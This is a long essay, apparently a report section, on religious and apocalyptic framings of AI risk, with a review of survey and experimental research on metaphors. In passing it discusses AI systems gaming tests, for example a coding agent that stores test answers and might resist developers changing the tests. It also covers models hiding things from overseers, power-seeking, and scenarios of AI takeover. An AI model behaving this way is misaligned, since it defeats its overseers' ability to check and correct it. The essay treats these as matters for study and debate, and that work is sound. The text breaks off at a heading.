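| A few who know | Inventors who see where the curves lead | Researchers who understand alignment |

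The row on salvation or ruin leaves out a difference between religious apocalypse and extinction. In a religious apocalypse, this world ends to make room for a better one. A book extract in ThePrint therefore objects to calling Hollywood disaster films "apocalyptic", since nothing better follows the disaster. Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge's Center for the Study of Existential Risk, applies the same distinction to extinction in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024). An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it and leaves the stars burning with nobody to care about them. Someone who fears only extinction therefore lacks the consolation of a better world to come. But many people who fear AI also hope for an enormously good future if alignment succeeds, and Thelot's pattern fits them much better.

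### A church, and the charge of being a cult

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, took the idea of a godlike mind literally. In 2015 he founded Way of the Future, a non-profit religious corporation in California, to promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". It taught that people who recognized a superintelligence as divine would get along with it better. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its money, about $170,000, to a civil rights fund. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests that the church was not very active. He reopened it in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it.

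Levandowski's church shows that a person can worship AI, or at least register a church for that purpose. But he welcomed a machine god, while the people Andreessen accuses of belonging to a cult mostly don't want anyone to build one.

Andreessen's charge is also partly about how a group behaves. Critics of LessWrong describe it as insular and fond of its own jargon. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to do good and often support work on AI risk. Many of them pledge a tenth of their income, much as churchgoers tithe. But LessWrong members answer one another's posts with long counterarguments, which most cult leaders would not tolerate. To settle the matter, someone would have to look at what happens to members who doubt or leave.

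Even a real cult can be right about a fact, but the charge that fear of AI catastrophe is a religion should change how much weight outsiders give to agreement inside the group. If a thousand people share a view because they all read the same essay, their agreement adds very little evidence beyond the essay's own arguments.

### The argument in steps

Thelot goes further than comparing. Because of the similarities, Thelot concludes that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, and that their main interest lies in the old, buried fears they reveal. This is a debunking argument, one that calls a belief unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

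1. People fear an AI catastrophe because they have inherited a religious pattern of thought.
2. That pattern makes people expect the end whether or not the end is coming.
3. So their fear is unjustified.

A likeness is not enough to support the premise about inheritance. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, and an asteroid's path has nothing to do with Revelation. The history of the ozone layer fits the six stages nearly as well. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it, other scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to cut the gases. Any warning about a large danger that people might still avert will roughly follow these stages.

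Comparing people with different religious backgrounds would be a better test. Geraci begins this comparison with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas allow that objects may have spirits. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them. He concludes that a culture's religion affects how it receives technology, which seems reasonable. But this evidence concerns how welcome robots are rather than whether people fear AI catastrophe, and Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, so the connection is visible only in hindsight.

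A test within one group would be easier to run. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members, 84% of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, and about 30% came from families without any. If inherited religion produces the fear, members from religious families should fear AI more than the others. Finding no difference would weaken the premise but not refute it, since people also pick up religious stories from books and films.

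The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* gives a Freudian reading of the late regrets of Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks. Hinton said in 2023 that recent progress in AI had changed his view of how soon machines might surpass people. His upbringing and unconscious were presumably much the same as before, so that progress seems a better explanation for his change of mind.

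A long record supports the premise that the pattern makes people expect the end regardless. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 public predictions of the apocalypse, none of which has come true. That is excellent evidence against using scripture to predict the date. It is weaker evidence about extinction in general, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction, so the list would contain only failures however good the forecasters were.

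The forecasters' methods also differ. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, all of whom have warned of disaster. It rates the evangelicals' claims as untrustworthy and suggests that religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger from AI compared with climate change. Even if one disagrees about Ord, the paper is right to compare the groups' evidence, because rejecting claims just for sounding apocalyptic would mean rejecting climate science too.

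### Why origin doesn't settle truth

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person may have other reasons for the belief. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring shape of benzene after dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. That image is thousands of years old and has nothing to do with chemistry, but chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves.

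Successfully debunking a widespread fear removes only the evidence that the fear itself provided. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of some danger is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that most of her neighbours fear it. If she believes that 60% of them would fear a real danger and only 20% would fear an unreal one, their fear is three times as likely if the danger is real. This raises her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If she is then persuaded that the neighbours grew up on stories of doom, and that 60% of them would be afraid either way, their fear is no longer evidence and her estimate returns to 10%. That 10% never depended on the neighbours, so the debunker can lower it only by discussing the danger itself.

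For AI, that means discussing claims such as instrumental convergence. Thelot describes this claim but does not say what is wrong with it.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements behind these ideas, including transhumanism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity through selective breeding, and warn that the greatest danger is aligning AI with the values of the Silicon Valley engineers who build it. Torres, who grew up among evangelicals expecting the apocalypse and later spent time in the movements, calls TESCREAL a "secular religion".

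Van Geuns, who reports their argument critically in The Immanent Frame, thinks it misjudges what eugenics was. Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and statistics developed alongside it. If ancestry were enough to condemn an idea, we would also have to reject statistical methods such as correlation. She wants to keep the phrase "secular religion", but as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign that people are making large claims about the future that need close examination.

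Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they ask, as Pope Leo does, whose values the machines will have. People can answer that by looking at what companies do now. A history of eugenics might suggest what to look for, such as assumptions about which lives are worth more, but it can't replace that evidence.

### When it matters where an idea came from

A belief's origin matters most when the belief has little other support. If someone feels that the end is near but cannot give a reason, learning that their culture has produced this feeling for two thousand years should make them trust it less. The same applies to details in a picture of the future that no argument supports.

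Moynihan's history helps to identify such details. Late medieval theologians, wanting to protect God's freedom, imagined a being of sheer power that nothing could restrain. They distinguished what God could do from what he had chosen to do, and Moynihan compares this with the difference between an unaligned superintelligence and an aligned one. The parallel suggests that whenever an argument about AI includes the step "and it could do anything", somebody should ask how, with which computers and how quickly. Sometimes there will be a good answer. If there isn't, people may have carried omnipotence over from theology by completing the analogy without checking it.

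The idea of a single decisive day deserves the same suspicion. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker assumed that control of a superintelligence would be either complete or absent, much as people at the Last Judgement are either saved or damned. Control of AI might also be all-or-nothing, but someone has to show that it is.

The German philosophers Karl Löwith and Hans Blumenberg had a similar dispute about progress. Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was Christian hope with God removed, and therefore illegitimate. Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea began modestly, when people noticed that their discoveries were adding up while the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. They only later used it to explain the purpose of all history, a question that Christianity had raised but no longer answered for them. Moynihan thinks the idea of existential risk may be growing in a similar way.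 A sensible worry about survival can expand to cover questions that religion used to answer, until people expect aligned AI to give final answers to everything. He admits that he overstretched in this way at the end of his own book on extinction, and now recommends making the world "survivable rather than solved".

### The same test for hope and for dismissal

If the debunking argument refuted fear of AI, it would refute hope more thoroughly, because some optimists are openly religious in their language. Kurzweil calls his work a spiritual quest and has written of the need for a new religion. A century ago, the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin taught, openly as theology, that intelligence was rising irresistibly towards a planetary mind. An optimist who says that AI will cure most diseases should still get a hearing, but should have to name the diseases and the trials. The claim that "intelligence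 will fulfil humanity's destiny" is too vague to check.

Confident dismissal of AI risk also draws on inherited beliefs. Some people are sure that no machine could rival a human because they believe, or their grandparents believed, that God made humans in his image. Others have inherited a story in which science keeps defeating superstition, so they assume that anyone who sounds like a prophet must be wrong. Moynihan remarks that people who unmask secular religions usually assume they have no religious leftovers of their own. If the debunking argument made fear of AI unjustified, it would make confident dismissal unjustified too, and everyone would have to stop talking about AI.

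Sceptics often appeal to past panics over new technology, most of which came to little. The Immanent Frame ends its introduction to the subject with this argument. It is a reasonable basis for starting with a low estimate of the risk, but it can't justify keeping the estimate low whatever happens next. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the brain, and nearly all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. That forecast can't be proved wrong yet, but it looks much less certain than it did in 2008.

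### A warning from inside the industry

Some of the sharpest criticism of religious thinking about AI risk comes from people who take the danger seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which appeared on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*), Amodei sets out the risks that worry him, from models with harmful goals to dictators who use AI to seize power. His first piece of advice is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way".

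He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this provoked a backlash, and that by 2026 politicians were mostly interested in AI's opportunities even though the real danger was closer. In a footnote, he applies the same criticism to prophecies of salvation.

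Amodei also argues against inevitability, which is more useful than the religious label. Pessimists reason from instrumental convergence that a model trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power. He replies that they have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. Their argument assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, which his company's research on personas gives reason to doubt. He still thinks some models could turn out both coherent and destructive for reasons nobody predicted, and that this possibility is enough to justify worry.

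In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei is attacking people for speaking too plainly or sounding weird. He calls the passage "asymmetric bothsidesism", an attempt to look moderate by criticizing two sides that are not equally at fault. He has a point about Amodei's definition, which combines a claim about probability with a complaint about tone. Someone might reason carefully and put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, or be fanatical and put it at 5%. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so he benefits if people regard calls for a complete halt as a kind of fervour. That is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't refute it, just as a religious background wouldn't refute the arguments of the people he criticizes.

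His own essay would also match much of Thelot's list, so readers who judged it by its form would put it in the category it warns against. He describes a rite of passage that will test humanity and may lead to slavery and destruction or to a beautiful society. He ends by trusting that people will find the strength to prevail, "seemingly at the last minute".

Amodei's warning differs from prophecy because he says what would change his mind. He allows that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects. In January he wanted limited rules, and wrote that stronger ones should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September, after the attack on Hugging Face, he was calling on the whole industry to slow down. Whether or not the attack was his reason, he had already told readers what kind of event should count as evidence for stronger rules.

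### Predictions that can fail

Asking for dates is the most practical way to tell a forecast from a faith, because a belief can never be proved wrong if its date is always postponed. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that human-level AI always seems to lie in the future, which makes the search for it look like a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world.

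A forecast differs from a religious prophecy in what people do after the predicted date has passed. Setting a date doesn't distinguish the two, because religious movements have set plenty of them. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many gave up, but others decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check.

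*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a good test case. It sounds apocalyptic, with AI systems taking over AI research within a few years and, in one of its two endings, killing everyone. But it also makes dated predictions about what AI systems will be able to do along the way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since graded the early predictions against what happened and published the results, including the misses, which people protecting a faith would have little reason to do.

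Accurate early predictions support the forecast of catastrophe less than one might think. Suppose an early prediction had an 80% chance of coming true if the catastrophe story is right, and a 60% chance if AI will advance quickly but harmlessly. When it comes true, someone who gave the catastrophe story a 10% chance should move to about 13%. Both sides expected faster programming tools, so the arrival of those tools does little to show which side is right. Predictions on which they disagree are much stronger evidence. For example, one side might expect models to hide more from their overseers as they become more capable, even after training against it, while the other might expect them to hide less. METR and other testers could measure that in a year.

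Optimists and sceptics can also be asked to make testable predictions. Kurzweil has long predicted the singularity for 2045, which at least gives a date to check. A sceptic who says that language models will never do some piece of research unaided could name the research and the year, and say what they would conclude if a model did it.

### Thiel's Antichrist

In the autumn of 2025 the investor Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is the deceiver who gains power over the world before Christ returns. Thiel drew on Revelation, the German jurist Carl Schmitt and René Girard, whose lectures he had attended at Stanford, as The Immanent Frame notes. His Antichrist is a figure who rises by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to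 prevent it, not AI itself. Thiel often cites Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where destruction comes suddenly while people are saying "peace and safety". According to press reports based on recordings, he said that the Antichrist of this century would want to stop all science, and he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

Other writers identify the Antichrist differently. Thelot thinks that in the fearful version of the AI story, the Antichrist is the superintelligence, which pretends to be kind while it gathers power. Paul Kingsnorth has also asked whether AI might be the Antichrist, and he wants people to resist the machine. If Thelot is right, Christians should slow AI down, but if Thiel is right, they should fear anyone who tries to. The Bible can't be used to settle the question because it doesn't mention AI. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians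 refers to an unnamed restrainer who holds back the lawless one, and a supporter of regulation could easily claim that role.

Belief in a coming end has led people to act in opposite ways. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching perfection too quickly, while the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, in Moynihan's account, threw off moral restraint to become divine sooner. Moynihan compares the Brethren to today's accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Some evangelicals ignore climate change because they expect the world to end soon. Members of the Panacea Society, an English group founded in 1919, bought houses in Bedford, which they believed was the site of the Garden of Eden, and waited there for Jesus. Kaebnick, in *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It*, sees the same range in responses to a godlike AI, from fleeing to preparing for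 the rapture. He would rather people understood the technology and regulated it well.

One claim in Thiel's lectures doesn't depend on the Bible. An authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere would have to monitor many computers in many countries. It might abuse that power and be very hard to remove. Scott Alexander's Gardener has the same problem. Pope Leo and Amodei also worry about concentrated power, though they see it among those who build AI as well as those who might restrain it.

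In this form the claim is a matter of degree. Suppose that an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that an international authority would lower this to 4% but bring a 3% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is worth having, because the total risk falls to about 7%. If the chance of tyranny is 8%, the total rises to about 12% and the authority does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures, but people can argue about them with evidence. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades without taking over any country, which counts against Thiel. But an authority over AI might need to look into far more places than nuclear inspectors do, which makes his worry more plausible.

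Framing this argument in biblical terms makes it harder to debate. If a promise of safety is a sign of the Antichrist, a regulator who offers better safeguards only looks more suspicious. The framing also draws attention away from private power, since a company that controlled the most capable AI and promised growth instead of safety wouldn't match the description. Without the Antichrist, Thiel's worry becomes a problem that the treaty's drafters can address by limiting what inspectors may see and making their powers expire unless governments renew them.

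## Do these images change what people believe about AI?

Few Americans spontaneously compare AI to a god, and even fewer compare it to a devil. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", and participants completed the sentence "AI is like …" in their own words. They then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. The researchers removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors.

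Software grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 categories. In the two largest, people compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator, or to a brain. About 1% (141 people) chose a god, and about 1% (78 people) chose a character from folklore, a category that includes angels and Satan. About 4% (498 people) chose a genie, a wizard or a fortune-teller. Altogether, about one person in 16 gave one of these supernatural answers.

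The question may have kept that number down because it was about how AI works. Someone who thinks of a calculator when explaining AI might still think of a demon when worrying about it. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but in a typical month fewer than 3% of participants were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults.

Two images from the AI risk debate appeared in the folklore category. One participant called the golem an extremely accurate comparison because it has no will of its own and will turn on its creator. Another chose the Antichrist, described as a friend everybody loves until it becomes their overlord. But other participants in this category compared AI to a fairy godmother, so any average for the category mixes hopes with fears.

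### Who trusts AI more?

People who compared AI to a god trusted it slightly more than others did and were more willing to use it. The table shows these differences after adjustment for age, sex, race, how often people used AI, and how warm, competent and human their metaphors made it sound. The trust scale runs from 1 to 5 and the willingness scale from 1 to 7.

| AI is like a … | Share of answers | Difference in trust | Difference in willingness to use it |
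|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | None clear | None clear |
| Brain | 10% | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | None clear | −0.15 |
| God | 1% | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Folklore character | 1% | None clear | None clear |
| Thief | 0.5% | −0.60 | −0.69 |

These differences are small, except among the 57 people who called AI a thief. Metaphors are also weak predictors of an individual's attitude. Demographics, date and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and the metaphor categories accounted for only another 3%.

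Calling AI a god is associated with trusting it, even though people who warn about superintelligence also call it godlike. The god category was among the warmest in the study, and a typical answer was that AI is like God because it knows everything. A few participants meant the comparison as a warning, including one who called godlike intelligence the biggest threat to our existence besides nuclear proliferation.

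The study can't show that the image causes the trust. People who already find AI impressive may choose grand comparisons, or generally enthusiastic people may both talk this way and trust new products. Participants gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, so writing "god" might also have influenced their later answers, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons to a god became more common over the period, but the researchers surveyed different people each month, so the results don't show whether any individual changed their mind.

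Cheng and colleagues say that their data don't support causal conclusions, but they suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. That may be good advice, but the table doesn't support it, since it doesn't show that switching from "god" to "tool" would make someone trust AI less.

### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

To test whether an image changes minds, researchers have to choose at random who reads it. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions.

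The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Among those who had read about a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The rest mostly wanted to look for causes or to improve things like schools and the economy. When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 chose the metaphor, and most chose the statistics. If talk of demons works the same way, we would learn little by asking people whether it has affected their view of AI.

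In a second experiment, with online participants, the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was almost the same as in the first. In a third, participants had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that used neither word. This made no difference to their proposals. The pair concluded that the word affects proposals only when it is part of the description of crime, because readers then apply a whole pattern of cause and remedy. That fits Gentner's account of analogy, in which people carry over connected systems of relations.

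The metaphor also had no effect when it came in the report's last sentence instead of its first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to mean that an early metaphor shapes how readers understand the facts that follow. If so, an article that opens by comparing AI to a summoned demon should influence readers more than one that closes with the comparison. But this experiment had only 190 participants before exclusions, too few to rule out a modest effect from a late metaphor.

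In all of these experiments except the ones on where to look for more information, people had to propose their own solutions. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) gave participants a list of policies to choose from, and the metaphor still affected their choices.

### The effect shrinks

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, followed up the version of the experiment that listed policies and found no effect. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands, with 253 people, and three in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026. Unlike the earlier studies, theirs included a neutral report that called crime a "problem". The original text also mentioned weakened defences and a city that had succumbed, which could reinforce either metaphor, so they wrote versions without these phrases.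 Readers of the beast, virus and neutral reports gave similar answers in every experiment.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had put one answer in the wrong category. Setting up neighbourhood watch programmes had counted as enforcement because 35 people in an earlier survey rated it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). When 242 people rated it in 2014, the average was 37. It was also the most popular option in the largest of the 2014 experiments, so reclassifying it mattered a great deal. With it counted as reform, readers of the beast report in that experiment were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than readers of the virus report.

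The pair also ran a new experiment with only two options, street patrols and better education. The table compares the results, using Steen and colleagues' original classification for the 2014 figures.

| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, students | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one-word metaphor | 253 | 71% | 54% |
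| Steen and colleagues, 2014, original text in the largest experiment | 350 | 52% | 58% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The reclassification is reasonable, but it came after the results were known, and it reversed the gap to match the prediction. The experiment with two options is better evidence because nobody could dispute how to classify the answers. Its gap of about 8 points is less than half the size of the 2011 gap. In their first paper, Thibodeau and Boroditsky emphasized that a metaphor could divide people more than political party does. But in the 2015 experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the gap between the metaphors.

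Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, asked 115 students and graduates the original open question, with inconclusive results. They found the expected effect only when they used a test for a difference in one direction and left out the quarter of participants who proposed enforcement and reform equally. When they included these participants, as the original study had done, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

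A 2018 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Stephanie Van Stee, which pooled the results of studies comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones, also found that the metaphors were slightly more persuasive. A single image probably changes the answers of a few people in every hundred. One mention of Lucifer is therefore unlikely to win over an audience, but the effect could still matter in a close vote or if people come across the same image every week.

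Steen and colleagues also found that, in the two experiments that asked for people's views before and after reading, support for enforcement rose whichever version they read. Among the Americans, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of this rise may come from the questions, since the earlier one was about the country's largest cities and the later one was about Addison. But a report of rising crime plausibly worries people more than the choice of metaphor does. Similarly, news that AI agents have attacked a company may affect opinion about equally whether the reporter calls them a swarm, a hive mind or a set of programs.

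### Headlines, magic and thoughts of God

Many people have only recently begun to think about AI, so an image might influence their views of it more than their views of police or schools, which they have had a lifetime to form. Studies of AI give some idea of this influence, although most of them don't test myths.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harms AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which were their greater concern throughout.

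This is good evidence against the complaint as far as it concerns public opinion. The experiments can't show what happens to a legislature's time or a foundation's budget, where an hour or a dollar spent on one problem can't be spent on another. The headlines also warned of danger without comparing AI to a demon or an angel, so the results show the effect of the warning more than of any image used to convey it.

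How people describe AI can affect what they do with it. Petersen and Almor's work on agents, instruments and blame is one example. Another is a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, described by Freire and colleagues, of people taking advice from ChatGPT. Participants who credited it with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to follow its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely. This was another correlation, but it may help to explain the trust that goes with calling AI a god, since an all-knowing god would be a good adviser whether or not it had feelings.

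Seeing AI as magical seems to have a similar appeal. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel use data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who know less about AI are usually more open to using it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, which accounted for their greater interest. They didn't think it was more capable or more ethical. The link between knowing less and being more open to AI was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

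That finding appears to conflict with the one by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who chose a genie, wizard or fortune-teller were slightly less willing to use AI. Both findings involve magic, but a person can feel awe at a machine without thinking of a genie, and some of the people who did think of one were worried. One wrote that a genie does what it is told "no matter the consequences", which is close to the warning Norbert Wiener took from such stories.

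Religion itself might also affect how people respond to AI. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright claimed, based on eight experiments with 2,462 participants, that reminding people of God makes them more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on things from films to dental treatment. They argued that thoughts of God make people feel small and remind them that humans make mistakes, which makes human advice less attractive. Don Moore and colleagues challenged the finding in the same journal in 2024, so we can't safely draw conclusions about AI from it. Even if it is correct, it concerns the effect of thinking about God, not of describing AI as a god.

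### How to test Lucifer against a plain description

A direct test would describe one AI risk in several ways while holding the facts constant. It could use the earlier example of a coding agent that stores the answers to its tests. Participants would each read one of four reports, assigned at random. The first would be a plain description. The second would add an opening comparison of the agent to Lucifer, and the third would add one to a genie. The fourth would use a vivid but non-mythic image, such as a runaway train, which a participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues suggested.

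The experiment includes the train report because a demon is frightening as well as mythic. Thibodeau and Boroditsky similarly note that replacing "beast" with "problem" in the neutral report on crime removes a metaphor but also changes how vivid and serious the text sounds. If the Lucifer report alarmed readers more than the plain one did, but no more than the train report did, the experimenters could attribute the difference to drama.

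All participants would then answer the same questions:

1. How likely is it that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 20 years?
2. Will this agent try to stop its developers from changing the tests?
3. Who is most to blame, the agent or the company?
4. What should the company do first?

The question about likelihood measures alarm. The other three measure understanding, and researchers could compare people's predictions with what such an agent does when developers change its tests. An image could affect alarm without affecting understanding, or the reverse. For example, the Lucifer report might leave people's estimates of catastrophe unchanged but lead them to expect resistance, blame the agent and ask for a shutdown instead of better tests. An experiment that asked only how worried people were would miss these changes.

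The crime studies show how to avoid some mistakes. Before the experiment, researchers should ask several hundred other people which remedies go with which image, and publish how they will classify participants' answers. They should also ask participants the same questions again a few weeks later, because a view held a minute after reading may not last.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two reports, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the difference were as big as the one Thibodeau and Boroditsky found among students in 2011, the researchers would need about 110 people for each report. If it were as small as the one in 2015, they would need about 660 for each, or more than 2,600 for all four. The 2015 experiment had about 260 people in each group, so by the same calculation it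 had a less than even chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. The true effect may be even smaller, because small experiments tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the difference.

People may react differently to a story they hold sacred. An evangelical who believes in Satan might take a comparison between AI and Lucifer more seriously than a secular reader would, or might resent it. The researchers would have to recruit enough religious participants to compare the groups. They would also have to vary the images, because a result about Lucifer might not apply to other myths.

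### Believers disagree about the danger

The religious responses to AI in earlier sections range from Pope Leo's call for shared rules to Paul Kingsnorth's suspicion that a spiritual power is at work. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI might kill everyone, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* asked several British Christian scientists and thinkers what they thought of the threat. Their answers were almost as varied, though they were a smaller group from one tradition.

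John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought that talk of human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if evil people used them. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, was suspicious of AI companies that had begun to call for caution just as their share prices looked shaky. He pointed out that people outside these companies had been urging caution for years. But he accepted that AI "potentially endangers much".

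The biophysicist David Watts called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on materialism. He argued that superintelligence could replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, and that rival groups of superintelligent robots would probably destroy one another. This is not very reassuring, because people would still have to live through the robots' war, and they could not easily cut off the electricity that they depend on for water, food and hospitals.

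Two of the others mentioned the Tower of Babel. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, used it to describe people who seek fame, fortune and security outside God through technology. He also complained of hype from companies promising utopia and from politicians and journalists afraid of Armageddon. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, saw a similar overreach in AI but found hope in the story, because God's plans for humanity continue after the tower. Both men used the story to criticise pride, and their criticism would apply even if AI turned out to be safe. Neither drew from it an estimate of how likely disaster is.

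None of the people in the article wanted Christians simply to reject AI. But a journalist chose them, and most have a scientific or professional interest in the subject, so we can't infer from their views what evangelicals in general think. A survey of churchgoers could ask how likely they consider an AI catastrophe and, separately, whether they connect AI with any story from the Bible. It would also need to record age and education, because these might explain a difference between churchgoers and other people.

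### Experts and officials

Experts choose many of the words that other people use for AI, and those words may mislead the experts too. Some language models produce text before they answer, which researchers call a "chain of thought" or a "reasoning trace". According to Freire and colleagues, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that these names have led even specialists to overestimate the models and pursue doubtful lines of research. Kambhampati and colleagues would prefer "intermediate computations".

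Melanie Mitchell criticizes such words using Drew McDermott's term "wishful mnemonic", a name that a programmer gives to part of a program in the hope that the code will live up to it. A programmer who labels a piece of code UNDERSTAND may start to believe that the program understands. The habit seems to be growing, as Ibrahim and Cheng used an automatic measure and found more and more human-like descriptions of AI in the abstracts of computer science papers.

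Such words probably influence experts more than images of demons do, because they don't look like metaphors. Experts are unlikely to mistake a demon for a literal description of a neural network, but "the model reasoned about the problem" can pass for one. It may also be partly right, which makes it harder to check. Plain substitutes can mislead too. Calling a language model a library is a useful reminder that it depends on what people have written, but, as the philosopher Harvey Lederman has argued, a model, unlike a library, can also combine that material into something new.

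In her 2024 *Science* essay *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, Mitchell extends the argument to law and policy, with copyright as one example. If training a model is like a student learning from books, it seems natural to allow it without asking the writers, but they have a stronger claim if it is more like storing compressed copies.

The Institute for Law & AI's survey of analogies, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers many more such cases. Maas sorts the analogies by what they describe, such as what AI is, how it works, how it relates to people, its function in society and its possible effects. This helps explain why officials can use different images without noticing that they disagree. Someone who calls AI a brain is describing how it works, while someone who compares it to nuclear weapons is describing its effects, and both could support the same law.

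Measuring how these comparisons influence officials would take a different kind of study. Researchers could, for example, give legislators' staff briefings that differ only in the comparison they use and see which rules the staff recommend. Without such a study, it is hard to separate the effect of an image from the effect of the events that led people to use it. Evangelicals Now reports that 70 British MPs and peers have called on the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and work towards an international ban. They may have heard AI compared to a demon or a rogue swarm, but an actual attack had also taken place two months earlier.

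## Can stories about evil machines change how AI systems behave?

Stories about AI can affect machines as well as people, because developers train language models on them. The training text contains *Paradise Lost* and *Frankenstein*, the plots of the *Terminator* films, and years of online argument about machines that deceive their makers. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from this material how an AI behaves, and then behave that way.

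### How a plot could become a habit

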